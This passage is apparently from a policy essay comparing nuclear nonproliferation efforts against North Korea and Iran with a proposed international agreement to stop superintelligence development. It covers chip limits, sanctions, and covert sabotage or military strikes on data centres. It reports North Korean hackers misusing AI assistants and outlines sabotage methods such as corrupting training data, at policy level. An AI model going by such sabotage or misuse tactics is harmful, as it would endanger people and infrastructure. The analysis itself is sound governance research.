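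North Korea shows no sign of yielding to pressure. Kim Yo Jong, the leader's sister, called the country's status as a nuclear power "absolute" in September, as Park reported in *Kim Yo Jong slams IAEA critics* (2026). In October, eleven countries and the European Union issued a statement supporting the sanctions, and North Korea's foreign ministry replied that pressure would not work, according to The Korea Times' *N. Korea slams multination statement backing anti-Pyongyang sanctions as 'strategic failure'* (2026).

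### How North Korea pays for all this

Sanctions on North Korea's coal and textile exports work by cutting off foreign money. The country has replaced much of that money by stealing cryptocurrency, which requires no ships, ports or willing customers.

In 2025 North Korea's hackers stole around $2 billion, most of it from the exchange Bybit. On 29 October 2026 they stole about $6.4 billion from another exchange, Binance, most of it in roughly 20 minutes. That brought the year's total to $7.4 billion, more than in the previous nine years combined, according to TRM Labs' *North Korea Has Stolen USD 12.8 Billion in Crypto*. TRM Labs, a blockchain-analysis company, attributes to North Korea 85% of the cryptocurrency that hackers stole worldwide in 2026, compared with 7% in 2020. South Korea's central bank has put the North's entire economy at around $30 billion a year.

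Thieves do not get to spend everything they steal. By 23 November the US government had helped to freeze, seize or return more than $2.9 billion of the Binance money, according to the US Department of Justice's *United States Files Action to Recover More Than $1 Billion in Cryptocurrency* (2026). Much of that was possible because some digital currencies are issued by companies that can freeze them. TRM Labs found that the thieves still held about $2.4 billion in currencies with no issuer. A researcher told Greig (2026), in *Feds announce seizure of $1.2 billion from Binance theft*, that the hackers usually hand their takings to Chinese money launderers for a lump sum or a percentage.

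More than $3 billion remains unrecovered. Even if launderers kept half of it and smugglers charged double the 2025 price of a chip, the rest would buy about 24,000 H100s. North Korea would still have to find sellers, but a lack of money would no longer prevent it from pursuing a large AI project.

Overseas labour brings in less. The Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team estimates that it earned the government $450 million to $800 million in 2025, with the state keeping 80–90% of each worker's wages. The best-paid workers are programmers who take remote jobs under false names and can earn up to $10,000 a month, about sixteen times the average wage of North Koreans working in Russia. In its final year, the UN panel cited an estimate that this remote work brought in $250 million to $600 million a year.

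North Korean programmers who work remotely for American companies need accomplices in the United States, because employers expect the laptops they issue to connect from American addresses. An accomplice receives the laptop and keeps it running while the programmer controls it from abroad. In July 2025 a court sentenced an Arizona woman to eight and a half years in prison for hosting laptops from more than 300 companies, in a scheme that earned over $17 million. In October 2026 prosecutors charged another 14 people and seized 187 devices, according to Reddy's *US announces sweeping crackdown on North Koreans working for American IT firms* (2026). Remote workers are also a security problem for AI developers, because an employee with the right permissions could copy a model without breaking in.

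### What it does with AI

North Korea has studied AI for years, but little is publicly known about its work. It set up an AI research institute in 2013, and its scientists have published work on battlefield simulation, nuclear reactor safety and monitoring the spread of disease. In 2025 state media showed Kim Jong Un inspecting attack drones said to use AI, and he later called such technology a top priority for the armed forces. Nobody outside the country has confirmed how well the drones work. There is no public evidence that North Korea has a computing cluster large enough to train a leading model. This is consistent with its researchers' known use of graphics cards made for home computers.

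North Korea's use of other people's models is much better documented. Anthropic reported in August 2025 that North Korean remote workers had used Claude to pass job interviews and do the work, and that some seemed unable to write code or correspond professionally without it. Before this, North Korea had to spend years training each worker. AI had therefore eased a shortage of skilled people without North Korea needing chips of its own.

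Hackers also use AI. In one scheme, they stole more than $400 million over 18 months by inviting people who work in cryptocurrency to video meetings, playing recordings of earlier victims to make the calls look genuine, and persuading the targets to install a supposed fix for a sound problem. Greig reports that some meetings included AI-generated videos of well-known industry figures. In November, Google described a suspected North Korean group that had abused victims' AI coding assistants to spread malicious software, according to Reddy's *North Korean hackers using AI coding assistant to spread malware* (2026).

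As with terrorist groups, a cap on training runs would come too late to affect any of this. Account checks at AI companies and better security at cryptocurrency exchanges are more direct defences.

### Failure, or a delay of 21 years?

Those who argue that the nuclear regime failed can point to North Korea, which joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, broke it, left it and built nuclear weapons. Inspectors discovered the cheating in 1992, while there was still time to act, but the strongest sanctions came about 25 years later.

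Almost 21 years passed between North Korea's accession to the treaty and its first test, even though it badly wanted a weapon. Defenders of the nonproliferation regime rightly count this as an achievement, but the treaty deserves credit for only part of the delay. North Korea admitted no inspectors for the first six years, and its reactor was new. By the early 1990s American intelligence thought the country had probably separated enough plutonium for one or two bombs. The only delay that outsiders clearly caused was the eight-year freeze, which followed from an inducement, although the treaty's inspectors had supplied the evidence that led to the negotiations. Allowing for the time needed to restart work, a fairer estimate of the delay outsiders caused is roughly a decade.

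The freeze also did lasting damage to the programme. North Korea never finished its two larger reactors, which could have made enough plutonium for dozens of bombs a year. SIPRI estimates that the country now has only about 40 kilograms of plutonium, enough for perhaps eight to ten bombs. Most of its potential arsenal depends on enriched uranium, which it pursued in secret while the plutonium plants were shut. The United States spent about $400 million on the oil and the reactor consortium, a sum that looks small given what the freeze prevented.

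An AI agreement could not count on nearly this much time. The table lists how long each stage took in North Korea and how many training runs of 10^26 FLOP ten thousand H100s could complete in that time, one after another.

| Stage | Time taken | Possible training runs |
|---|---|---|
| Joining the NPT to first inspections | 6 years 5 months | 20 |
| Special inspection request to Agreed Framework | 20 months | 5 |
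| Length of the freeze | 8 years | 25 |
| Announced withdrawal to first test | 3 years 9 months | 12 |
| First test to a full ban on coal exports | 10 years 10 months | 34 |

The delay formula gives an even less encouraging result. If the computing needed for a given capability falls threefold a year, keeping that capability from a refuser for 21 years would mean limiting the refuser to about a ten-billionth of the computing used at the frontier. For a model that takes 10^26 FLOP today, that is 10^16 FLOP, which one H100 can do in ten seconds. Even if the computing needed fell only twofold a year, the limit would be about half a day on a single chip. No limit on hardware could hold a refuser to so little. A delay of decades would require the research that reduces the computing needed to slow almost to a stop everywhere.

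A realistic equivalent for AI is much shorter. The next four countries to build the bomb did so four to nineteen years after the United States, and North Korea's delay was slightly longer than nineteen years. Downloadable AI models have usually matched the capabilities of closed ones four to ten months later. By this very rough comparison, an AI agreement that delayed a determined state by a year or two would do about as well as the NPT did with North Korea.

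This also means that pressure has to start earlier. Diplomats could spend 20 months bargaining over Yongbyon because reactors make plutonium slowly. Members of an AI agreement would need to set penalties in advance and apply them as soon as they discovered a suspicious cluster. Because they would be acting before anyone had proved what the cluster was for, they would sometimes punish an innocent country.

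### Libya, and what North Korea said it learned

Libya is the standard example of a state that accepted a bargain. After Muammar Gaddafi renounced his nuclear and chemical weapons in December 2003, American aircraft flew centrifuge parts and documents to Tennessee, and inspectors supervised the destruction of thousands of empty chemical bombs, though Gaddafi secretly kept some mustard-gas shells. The United States lifted most of its sanctions in 2004 and restored full diplomatic relations in 2006. Western oil companies returned. Gaddafi complained that the rewards were smaller than he had expected.

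In February 2011 Libyans rose against Muammar Qaddafi. The Security Council authorised force to protect civilians, NATO aircraft bombed his army, and rebels killed him in October. Within days of the first air strikes in March, North Korea's foreign ministry said that the United States had used promises of security and better relations to disarm Libya and had then attacked it. In 2018, when the American national security adviser, John Bolton, proposed Libya as a model for North Korea's disarmament, a senior North Korean diplomat replied that her country had sacrificed a great deal to avoid Libya's fate.

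North Korea had tested two nuclear weapons before the 2011 intervention in Libya and had every reason to look for a respectable argument for keeping them, so its decision to keep them can't simply be attributed to Libya. Libya also had no bomb to give up, only crates of parts and a design. But the argument from Libya is persuasive to any government that fears being overthrown, and the Western powers made it more so by helping to remove a leader they had rewarded less than eight years earlier. Such a government has little reason to trust a promise not to attack if a change of circumstances can cancel it.

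Small states may be easier to persuade to join an AI agreement than the NPT. Under the MIRI draft, the United States and China would also give up superintelligence, so a small state would not be giving up a weapon that its rivals kept. But the two powers would still have their armies, their existing models and most of the world's chips. A ruler who wanted AI mainly as protection against invasion would need to be offered more than a share of the technology's benefits.

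### What an AI agreement could offer and withhold

The MIRI Technical Governance Team, in an essay on countries that stay outside its proposed agreement, suggests several rewards for joining. Members could use the coalition's computing clusters for socially useful work. Richer members would give poorer ones technical help and pay most of the cost of monitoring, especially in the early years. Former AI developers could take paid jobs in safer research, which would also make them more expensive to hire for a state that refused to join.

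Supervised computing, like the reactors promised to North Korea in 1994, offers a state a safer version of what it says it wants, but it is much faster to deliver. The reactor consortium spent more than $1.5 billion without completing a reactor, whereas a provider can open a cloud account in an afternoon. If the chips stay in member countries, a state that quits the agreement cannot take them with it.

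But a provider can close the account just as quickly, as foreign users of Anthropic's best models found in June 2026. A government that has watched this happen may prefer to own a few thousand chips. To make the offer credible, the agreement would have to restrict the grounds for suspending access, require notice except in emergencies, and spread the computing over providers in several countries. Privacy would be another obstacle, because supervisors who can check for forbidden training may also see what a government is working on.

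The proposal would deny outsiders chips and chipmaking equipment, ban imports of their AI services and, if necessary, add trade sanctions and visa bans. These measures would put the most pressure on a rich trading country whose AI industry sells abroad, and the least on North Korea, which exports no AI services and is already under almost every available sanction. Inducements would not tempt North Korea much either, because its hackers profit from the kind of work that supervised clusters would forbid. They are better suited to the many governments that have no strong wish to build dangerous AI but don't want to be left behind, and each government that joins would leave one fewer place to hide chips.

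The MIRI Technical Governance Team calls North Korea a good historical example of how the world can deal with a country that pursues dangerous technology, citing the "crippling sanctions" that followed its withdrawal from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. The example supports a weaker claim, that sanctions made the bomb expensive and may have discouraged other countries. They did not stop North Korea from building it. Punishment afterwards would be useless for a technology that the team believes could kill everyone the first time someone builds it.

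### The protecting power

China accounts for more than 90% of North Korea's recorded trade. North Korean exports collapsed within a year when China enforced the 2017 sanctions. After China and Russia lost interest in enforcing them, coal exports recovered and North Korea sent new workers abroad. Compliance by most other countries changed much less over those years and had much less effect.

China has never wanted North Korea to have nuclear weapons, but it is more afraid of a collapse on its border or a unified Korea allied to the United States. President Xi Jinping visited Pyongyang in June 2026 on his first foreign trip of the year and praised an "invincible friendship", according to The European Conservative's *Expert Analysis Estimates Size of North Korean Nuclear Arsenal* (2026). Russia's interest is newer and more practical, since it has needed shells, soldiers and labour for its war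 in Ukraine.

To protect a foreign AI project, a state would need control of a chip supply more than a veto in the Security Council. Russia can veto resolutions and send oil, but it makes no competitive AI chips and has to smuggle in the ones it uses. China could supply the hardware for a North Korean cluster from a small part of Huawei's output. The United States and its allies could do the same for a friendly government, and Washington has shielded partners outside the NPT, above all Israel, from pressure over their nuclear weapons.

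If China and the United States both joined an agreement and enforced it, a small state that refused to join would have no supplier to replace the chips it lost. But neither could easily punish the other for protecting a client state, because the agreement would collapse if either walked out. American governments faced a mild version of this problem when they hesitated to sanction large Chinese banks over North Korean business, for fear of damaging the American economy. The two governments would have to agree at the start on what each must cut off when a friendly country refuses the rules, before either has a particular client to defend.

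## Sabotage and military force: the record with Iran and the proposals for data centres

Governments have tried more kinds of pressure on Iran than on almost any other country suspected of seeking nuclear weapons: inspections, sanctions, a computer worm, a negotiated deal, assassinations and two bombing campaigns. Iran has been a party to the NPT since 1970. It has no nuclear weapons to deter an attack, so the United States and Israel have taken steps there that no country has dared to take in North Korea.

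### Secret plants, sanctions and a computer worm

In August 2002 an exiled opposition group announced that Iran was secretly building a plant at Natanz to enrich uranium. Natural uranium contains 0.7% uranium-235. Enrichment raises that share to up to 5% for fuel in most power stations and around 90% for a bomb. Building Natanz may not have broken any rule, because Iran did not have to declare a new plant until 180 days before bringing in nuclear material. But inspectors who followed up the announcement found that Iran had hidden uranium imports and experiments for years, which was a clear violation.

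Diplomacy worked for a while. In October 2003, six months after American troops took Baghdad, Iran promised Britain, France and Germany that it would suspend enrichment. US intelligence agencies believe it also stopped developing a warhead that year, though Israel and some experts contend that it secretly kept key parts of the effort (Arab News, *US intelligence indicates limited new damage to Iran’s nuclear program, sources say*, 2026). The suspension then broke down. In early 2006 the IAEA's board reported Iran to the Security Council, and Iran stopped letting inspectors visit undeclared places at short notice. In 2009 the American, British and French leaders revealed a second enrichment plant, Fordow, which Iran had dug into a mountain.

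The Security Council passed four rounds of sanctions between 2006 and 2010. The United States and the European Union then sanctioned Iran's banks and oil trade, and Iranian oil exports fell by more than half. Over the same years, Iran still went from a few hundred centrifuges to about 19,000. The sanctions did help bring Iran to serious negotiations, in which Washington dropped its demand that Iran give up enrichment altogether.

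The United States and Israel also reportedly attacked Natanz with Stuxnet, a computer worm that security researchers discovered in 2010. The plant's control computers were not connected to the internet, so the worm probably arrived on portable drives. It changed the speed of the centrifuges until some broke, while showing the operators normal readings. The Institute for Science and International Security, a Washington research group, estimated that Iran lost about 1,000 of its nearly 9,000 centrifuges. The worm spread beyond the plant and infected around 100,000 computers, most of them in Iran.

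Officials in the Obama administration thought Stuxnet had delayed Iran's nuclear programme by 18 months to two years. The researcher Ivanka Barzashka later argued that the delay was small or nonexistent, because Iran's output of enriched uranium kept rising. They could argue about the delay because IAEA inspectors were still visiting Natanz and counting the centrifuges.

### The 2015 deal and its clock

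In July 2015 Iran reached a deal with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China. American negotiators designed it around breakout time, the time Iran would need to enrich enough uranium for one bomb. (Building the bomb itself would take longer.) They estimated Iran's breakout time at two to three months and wanted at least a year, so that other governments would have time to notice, debate a response and act. They used that target to calculate how much equipment and uranium Iran could keep.

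Iran agreed to run only 5,060 centrifuges for ten years. For fifteen years it would enrich uranium to no more than 3.67% and keep no more than 300 kilograms of it. Inspectors could monitor the workshops that made centrifuge parts, so that Iran could not easily equip a secret plant.

The drafters of an AI agreement could calculate a chip limit in the same way. To give the other parties a year's warning of a 10^26 FLOP training run, they would have to limit a state to about 3,200 H100s. But if the computing needed fell tenfold a year, a year later those chips could produce the same model in about five weeks, and the limit would have to drop to 320 chips to restore a year's warning. Better centrifuges also shortened Iran's breakout time, though far more slowly.

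IAEA inspectors repeatedly confirmed that Iran was keeping to the limits. President Trump nevertheless withdrew from the deal in May 2018 and restored American sanctions, objecting that the limits would expire and that the deal ignored Iran's missiles. A year later Iran began to break the limits one by one. In April 2021 an attack that Iran blamed on Israel cut the power at Natanz, and two days later Iran announced that it would enrich uranium to 60%. By July 2024 the US Secretary of State put breakout time at one or two weeks.

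Iran also ended short-notice visits by inspectors in 2021 and, in June 2022, removed the monitoring equipment installed under the deal. As a result, inspectors lost track of how many centrifuges and key parts Iran was making, and the IAEA (2025) reported that it would not be able to recover that knowledge.

### Two bombing campaigns

On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its safeguards obligations. That day Iran declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit it on 13 June, but Israel started bombing Iran that morning, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). On 22 June the United States dropped fourteen of its heaviest bunker-busting bombs, twelve of them on Fordow. Fighting stopped two days later. Iran's government put its dead at more than 1,000.

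The strikes destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants known to be working, but they probably did not destroy the uranium. Iran had about 440 kilograms enriched to 60%, enough for about ten bombs after further enrichment. The cylinders holding it are about the size of scuba tanks, according to Ynet's *Five months into US-Israeli strike campaign, Iran's nuclear program remains a threat* (2026). The IAEA believes roughly half of the uranium was in tunnels at Isfahan. The Institute for Science and International Security thinks the Isfahan stock may be as much as 287 kilograms, with up to 80 more at Fordow. US intelligence reportedly believes Iranians can still reach the Isfahan stock through a narrow opening.

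Britain, France and Germany then restored the UN sanctions that the 2015 deal had lifted. The deal's drafters had expected Russia or China to veto such a step, so they arranged for sanctions to return thirty days after a complaint unless the Security Council voted to keep them off. A veto could block that vote but could not stop the sanctions from returning. They returned through this procedure, known as snapback, on 27 September 2025, three weeks before it was due to expire. Russia and China refused to recognise the result. An AI agreement could copy the procedure, but it would still depend on the cooperation of states that trade with the offender.

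On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel attacked again and killed Iran's Supreme Leader, Ali Khamenei. A truce in April led to a memorandum in June that called for Iran, at a minimum, to dilute its enriched uranium in return for a waiver of sanctions, according to AP's *US and Iran sign initial deal to end war, ease sanctions* (2026). Analysts saw a familiar trade of nuclear limits for sanctions relief, according to Hussain's *2 wars later, US-Iran nuclear diplomacy returns to square one* (2026).

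The memorandum did not end the fighting. In July American intelligence analysts judged that further strikes were unlikely to soften Iran's position, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *US Intelligence Says Military Action Unlikely to Change Iran’s Negotiating Position* (2026). The two governments were negotiating quietly in November, according to Salem's *US and Iran are quietly negotiating as Middle East remains on edge* (2026). By 7 December the talks had stalled, the two sides were still exchanging strikes, and the US Navy was blockading Iranian ports. "It was the Americans who bombed the negotiating table," Iran's foreign minister said, according to ABC News' *Iran live updates* (2026).

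### What each measure bought

| Measure | Estimated effect | Who estimated it | What inspectors could see afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN and Western sanctions, 2006–2015 | No agreed figure | – | Declared sites only, without short-notice visits elsewhere |
| Stuxnet, about 2009–2010 | 18 months to two years, or almost nothing | Obama administration officials; Barzashka | As much as before |
| 2015 deal | Breakout time rose from 2–3 months to a year | Obama administration | Much more than before |
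| US withdrawal, 2018 | Breakout time fell to one or two weeks by 2024 | US Secretary of State | No centrifuge production after 2022 |
| Strikes of June 2025 | Time to build a bomb rose from 3–6 months to 9–12 | US intelligence | No bombed sites and no enriched uranium |
| Return of UN sanctions, September 2025 | No agreed figure | – | Still no bombed sites |
| War of 2026 | No further delay by May | US intelligence | Only the Bushehr power station in the latest quarter |

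Early estimates of how far the June 2025 strikes had set Iran back varied widely. A leaked early assessment by the Pentagon's intelligence agency put the delay at months, while the Pentagon's spokesman soon said one to two years. Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA, thought Iran could be enriching some uranium again within months. The estimates differed partly because they covered different things, since a country can restart a few centrifuges long before it can build a bomb. The later intelligence estimate implies that the strikes added about six months.

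That is less than the deal added, though the two figures are not strictly comparable because one covers only the uranium and the other a finished weapon. Officials also had reasons to make their policy look good. The strikes may have done more harm to the programme than estimated, because Israel killed many of Iran's leading nuclear scientists. David Albright, a former inspector quoted by Arab News, said that knowledge can't be bombed but "know-how certainly can be destroyed". Iran still has no known bomb 24 years after the world learned about Natanz, and supporters of force can reasonably claim some credit for that.

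The damage to inspection is easier to establish. Before the second war, Iran told the IAEA that the attacks had made normal safeguards "legally untenable and materially impracticable", according to PBS's *UN nuclear watchdog says it's unable to verify*. Iran has not let inspectors into any of the bombed sites since June 2025. In November 2026 inspectors still did not know exactly where the new Isfahan plant was or whether it held nuclear material. Murphy's *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (2026) reports that the United States, Britain, France and Germany told the IAEA's board that inspectors had lost track of the highly enriched uranium for a year and a half. The UK government's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in Iran* (2026) says the agency can no longer confirm that Iran has not diverted any material.

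An attack on a computing project would have a similar weakness. Bombs can destroy chips but not the copies of a model that its owners keep elsewhere. Even an unfinished training run usually leaves saved versions that engineers can resume from.

### Osirak: did bombing slow Iraq or drive it on?

People who argue about preventive strikes usually cite Osirak, a French-built research reactor near Baghdad that Israel bombed on 7 June 1981, before it had started up. The attack killed ten Iraqi soldiers and a French engineer. Israel's prime minister, Menachem Begin, said that Iraq had planned to use the reactor to make bombs.

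Defenders of the strike point out that Iraq never rebuilt the reactor and had no bomb when it invaded Kuwait in 1990. If Osirak had run for nine years, Saddam Hussein might have had enough plutonium for several weapons, and the coalition that drove him out of Kuwait might not have dared to fight. Dick Cheney, the American defence secretary during that war, later thanked the commander of Israel's air force for making his job easier.

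Historians with access to Iraqi scientists and documents are more sceptical. Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer concluded that the reactor was poorly suited to making plutonium for weapons, and that French technicians and IAEA inspectors would have made cheating difficult. In her account, Iraq had no firm plan before the attack but was drifting towards the option of building a bomb. Afterwards, Saddam Hussein released the physicist Jafar Dhia Jafar from detention to lead a secret enrichment programme. It had far more money and people than before, and inspectors did not see it.

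Both sides could be partly right. The strike closed one route to a bomb, and the programme that replaced it had not produced one after ten years. But the strike also strengthened Iraq's determination and moved the work to places that nobody was watching, so by 1991 Iraq was much closer to a weapon than outsiders thought. The 1991 war ended the programme because the victors could force Iraq to accept inspectors.

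Syria is a better example for supporters of force. In September 2007 Israel destroyed a building in the Syrian desert that the IAEA later judged was very likely a reactor, built with North Korean help. Syria did not retaliate and is not known to have tried to build another. Israel did not officially acknowledge the strike for more than ten years, which let the Syrian government avoid admitting what it had lost. Syria was also much weaker than Iran and relied on foreign help that it could not easily replace.

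A refusing state that depends on smuggled AI chips would resemble Syria in that respect. Iran can make its own centrifuges, but hardly any refusing state could make an H100. If the embargo held, bombing ten thousand H100s could set a state back for years. But if the state could collect replacements in only one year, and the computing needed to train a given model fell tenfold in that time, it would need only a thousand chips to train the same model in the same four months. Those would be harder to detect than the ones it had lost.

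### Article XII of the MIRI draft

The MIRI draft appeared five months after the strikes of June 2025 and cites them as a precedent for its rules on force, along with Stuxnet and the 1998 bombing of Iraq. Its article XII lets any party take "Protective Actions" if there is credible evidence that someone is working towards superintelligence in violation of the agreement's limits, or is about to. The target can be a party, a former party, a state that never joined or a private group.

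Except in an emergency, a party must first try measures such as trade restrictions, asset freezes, visa bans and an appeal to the Security Council. If these fail, it may sabotage the project through its computers, seize the chips, or use military force to disable the hardware and supporting facilities.

The draft restricts such attacks. They must be necessary and proportionate. The attacker must limit harm to civilians where practical and publish a statement naming the activities and assets it is targeting and the conditions under which it will stop. It may not use the attack to take territory or resources or to overthrow a government. The other parties promise not to retaliate. Afterwards, the governing council reviews the attack and can order extra monitoring, demand that the attacker surrender AI hardware, or call for sanctions if it went too far.

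Scher and colleagues say that most agreements leave such threats unspoken. They prefer to state them because some governments may wrongly believe that superintelligence would serve them. Warnings about its dangers would not deter those governments, they argue, but a clear threat might. Scher and colleagues also hope that written rules will make abuse less likely.

However, the rules have large gaps. An attacker needs nobody's permission and decides for itself what counts as credible evidence. The review comes only after the attack, and the council can't penalise the United States or China because each can veto its decisions. The article also requires an attacker to show that the work was "aimed at" superintelligence, which might mean knowing what a foreign laboratory's managers intended. A training run above 10^24 FLOP would break the limits but wouldn't be enough to prove that aim.

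### Deterrence without a treaty

Some strategists think that threats of sabotage could hold back the great powers even without a signed agreement. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) calls this mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang then led the data company Scale AI.

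The proposals for attacking data centres start from the fears of a government whose rival is close to building superintelligence. If the rival succeeds, it could dominate everyone else, and if it loses control of the system, everyone could die. The government would therefore rather wreck the project than let it finish. If every major power understands this, none can expect to complete such a project, and each has less reason to race.

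A government would escalate in stages, starting by spying on the project. It could then sabotage the training covertly, for example by corrupting the data or making chips fail more often. After that it could move to open cyberattacks on the data centre's cooling or power, then missiles, and finally threats against targets unrelated to AI. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think missiles would probably be unnecessary.

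They propose this mainly for rivals such as the United States and China. For terrorists and "rogue actors", whom they consider less predictable, they recommend denying access to AI chips, protecting the parameters of powerful models and building safeguards into the models. Their theory therefore offers little help against a refusing state that already has the chips. They also say satellite images can easily reveal undeclared data centres, but this is true only of big ones.

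The two approaches could support each other. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang doubt that a voluntary halt would last without verification and the threat of force, and article XII supplies that threat. They also expect the fear of sabotage to persuade governments to accept inspections, because a state that can show its data centre runs only consumer services is less likely to have it sabotaged.

### What a threat against a data centre needs

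Any such threat requires other governments to discover the project in time. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) suggests that a standoff based on sabotage might arise by default, but would be stable only if each side could see enough of the other's work and could disrupt it. The United States and Israel had more than two decades between the exposure of Iran's Natanz site and their first air strikes on it. A state with ten thousand H100s would need about four months for a 10^26 FLOP run. In that time, analysts would have to find the site, work out what it was doing and persuade political leaders to act.

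Working out what the site is doing could be the hardest part. Inspectors can measure how far a country has enriched its uranium, and uranium enriched to 60% has hardly any civilian use. From outside, a data centre training a forbidden model looks much like one serving a chatbot. AI abilities also improve gradually, so governments may not agree about when a project becomes dangerous enough to attack.

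The attacker must then be able to reach the target. Data centres above ground are easy to damage, and even a hardened one needs electricity and a way to release heat. Cyberattacks are less certain to work, because a government that expects them will cut its training computers off from the internet. Stuxnet reached computers at Natanz that were isolated in this way. According to news reports in 2015, the United States tried a similar attack on North Korea at about the same time as Stuxnet, but failed because it could not get the worm onto the right machines.

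An attacker must decide whether to keep sabotage secret. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang note that training runs often go wrong unpredictably, which gives an attacker cover. But a state that thinks its run failed by accident will try again, so secret sabotage can delay a project without deterring the next one. A state might also mistake an ordinary fault for sabotage and retaliate against a country that did nothing. The attacker, too, may misjudge who is responsible if the chips belong to a front company or are in a country that knows nothing about the project.

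Finally, a policy of strikes needs some way to end the fighting that follows. Iran answered the American strikes of June 2025 by firing missiles at a US base in Qatar after giving warning, and the war ended a day later. In the 2026 war, however, Iran choked traffic through the Strait of Hormuz, which had carried about a fifth of the world's oil, and ships there were still under attack in December. Governments had not agreed on an escalation ladder in either case. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang want the AI powers to agree on one beforehand and to build large data centres away from cities. That might help between the United States and China, but a state that refuses limits on AI computing has less reason to follow rules written to make attacks on it safer.

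Better security could make the arrangement more dangerous. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if leading AI projects learned to resist hacking and other sabotage, only a missile attack could still threaten them. Governments would then have to choose between accepting a project they feared and starting a war.

### The law on self-defence

The UN Charter forbids states to use or threaten force against one another, with two main exceptions. The Security Council can authorise force, and under article 51 a state can defend itself "if an armed attack occurs". Article XII of the MIRI draft relies on the self-defence exception and argues that the speed and scale of the danger may require action before any attack.

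Many lawyers accept that a state may strike first when an attack is about to happen. The classic test requires a need for self-defence that is instant and overwhelming and leaves no time to deliberate. It comes from an American diplomatic protest over the *Caroline*, a ship that British forces destroyed in American waters in 1837. Attacking earlier, against a danger that may not develop, is usually called preventive war, and most governments consider it illegal. The Security Council, including the United States, unanimously condemned Israel's attack on Osirak. In 2004 a panel appointed by the UN Secretary-General advised that a state with good evidence of a distant threat should take the matter to the Council.

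A training run is not an armed attack, and few lawyers would say that starting one makes an attack imminent. Supporters of article XII can reply that the imminence test assumes a victim who can see an attack coming or survive it, while a superintelligence might leave no chance to respond. This is a serious argument for changing the law, but it would excuse almost any attack by a government that claimed to be frightened enough. The Bush administration made a similar case in 2002 about weapons of mass destruction and invaded Iraq the next year.

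The parties' promise not to treat a Protective Action as aggression would have limited legal effect. It can't remove the rights of a state that never signed, and the UN Charter overrides any treaty that conflicts with it. The promise would still matter politically, because the United States and China could veto any condemnation by the Security Council, leaving an illegal attack unpunished.

These rules can also cover sabotage by computer. A group of legal experts convened by a NATO-backed centre in Estonia agreed that Stuxnet had been a use of force, though they disagreed on whether it was an armed attack that would have entitled Iran to fight back. The International Court of Justice advised in 1996 that threatening force is illegal in any circumstances where using it would be. This is a legal problem for open threats of missile strikes on data centres, with or without a treaty.

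### Refusers with nuclear weapons

Article XII makes no exception for countries with nuclear weapons. Taken literally, it means its parties are prepared to bomb a data centre in Russia or North Korea, or in the United States or China if either cheated. North Korea's arsenal makes an attack there far riskier than in 1994, when the Clinton administration considered one.

Someone convinced that superintelligence would kill everyone could answer that even a nuclear war would be less bad. That follows if the premise is certain, but a president would have to act on disputed intelligence about a model that might be harmless. The refusing state would know this and might doubt the threat. Covert sabotage carries less risk of nuclear retaliation, and governments would probably try it first, but the failed attack on North Korea shows that it can fail.

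A government that expected to come under attack for its AI programme would also have one more reason to want a nuclear weapon first. Iran and Iraq were bombed when they had no nuclear weapons, while North Korea, which has them, has not been. The Yeshiva World's *Western Analysts* reported in June 2026 that Western officials saw a greater risk of Iran secretly pursuing a bomb than before the first strikes. The officials may be wrong, but the strikes were meant to reduce that risk.

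### Force as a pretext

The ban on regime change and wider military aims in article XII looks sensible, but the 2026 war shows how hard it would be to keep. American leaders repeatedly gave stopping an Iranian bomb as a central reason for the war, yet the opening strikes killed Iran's leader. Israel hit some nuclear sites, but American attacks concentrated on conventional forces, the leadership and the arms industry, according to Arab News' intelligence sources. The White House argued that these attacks destroyed the shield protecting the nuclear programme. By that reasoning, almost any military target could count as relevant to the programme.

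An attacker could similarly use the case against an AI project to justify striking other targets. A data centre needs power stations, cables, ports and engineers, and the government may also use it for banking or air defence. Other governments could at least compare the public statement that article XII requires with the targets actually hit, but they could do little more if the attacker had a veto. Having a court or a panel of scientists judge the evidence before an attack would be a stronger safeguard, but the draft's supporters fear there will not be time.

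### Burying and scattering the chips

After a first strike, the country that was attacked knows better what to protect. Iraq scattered its nuclear work after the 1981 strike. Iran had already put Fordow under a mountain. Al-Monitor's *Could Iran’s nuclear ambitions harden as war escalates?* (2026) reports that Iran has also been digging at another site near Natanz, known as Pickaxe Mountain, which Trump has repeatedly threatened to bomb. Eric Brewer, a former US intelligence analyst, told Reuters that Iran's uranium is probably in places too deep for American bombs.

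Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang reply that burying a data centre is much harder. They estimate that construction would take three to five times as long as usual, and that a project aimed at dominance would cost several hundred billion dollars. Saboteurs could also reach the site during construction. This argument is persuasive for the world's largest computing sites, but it applies less to a refuser with ten thousand H100s, which would fit in a medium-sized underground hall. Their cooling equipment would still have to reach the surface somewhere, and an attacker could target it there.

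Scattering the chips makes training somewhat slower and creates traffic between the sites that outsiders might detect. A state could also put some of its chips in hospitals or universities, where few governments would be willing to bomb them. These steps take time, so the threat of a strike might slow a project even if nobody carried it out. But the threat would also push the project out of inspectors' sight, as the strikes on Iran did.

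Scher and colleagues mention another way to gain time, which is for governments to destroy existing AI chips and close the factories. A country that wanted to build superintelligence might then need a decade or more to create its own chip industry, and other countries would almost certainly notice. Scher and colleagues reject this option because they think that monitoring can work and that the world would lose useful AI services. Destroying the chips and factories would, however, make the situation more like the nuclear case, giving diplomats years rather than weeks to act before anyone considered bombing.

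### Groups with no data centre

Article XII covers private groups as well as states, but most private groups have no AI facility of their own to bomb. They run their AI either in a company's data centre or on a few chips in a rented flat, and destroying those chips would leave every other copy of the model intact.

Deterrence is also weaker against such groups. They often have no territory or economy to threaten, and some of their members expect to die. The government of the country where they are hiding may know nothing about them. In 2014 the United States justified air strikes on the Islamic State in Syria by arguing that the Syrian government was unable or unwilling to stop the group. Many governments dispute that doctrine, and it arose in response to armed attacks that had already happened. Using it to bomb an apartment building over sixteen graphics processors would be very hard to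 defend.

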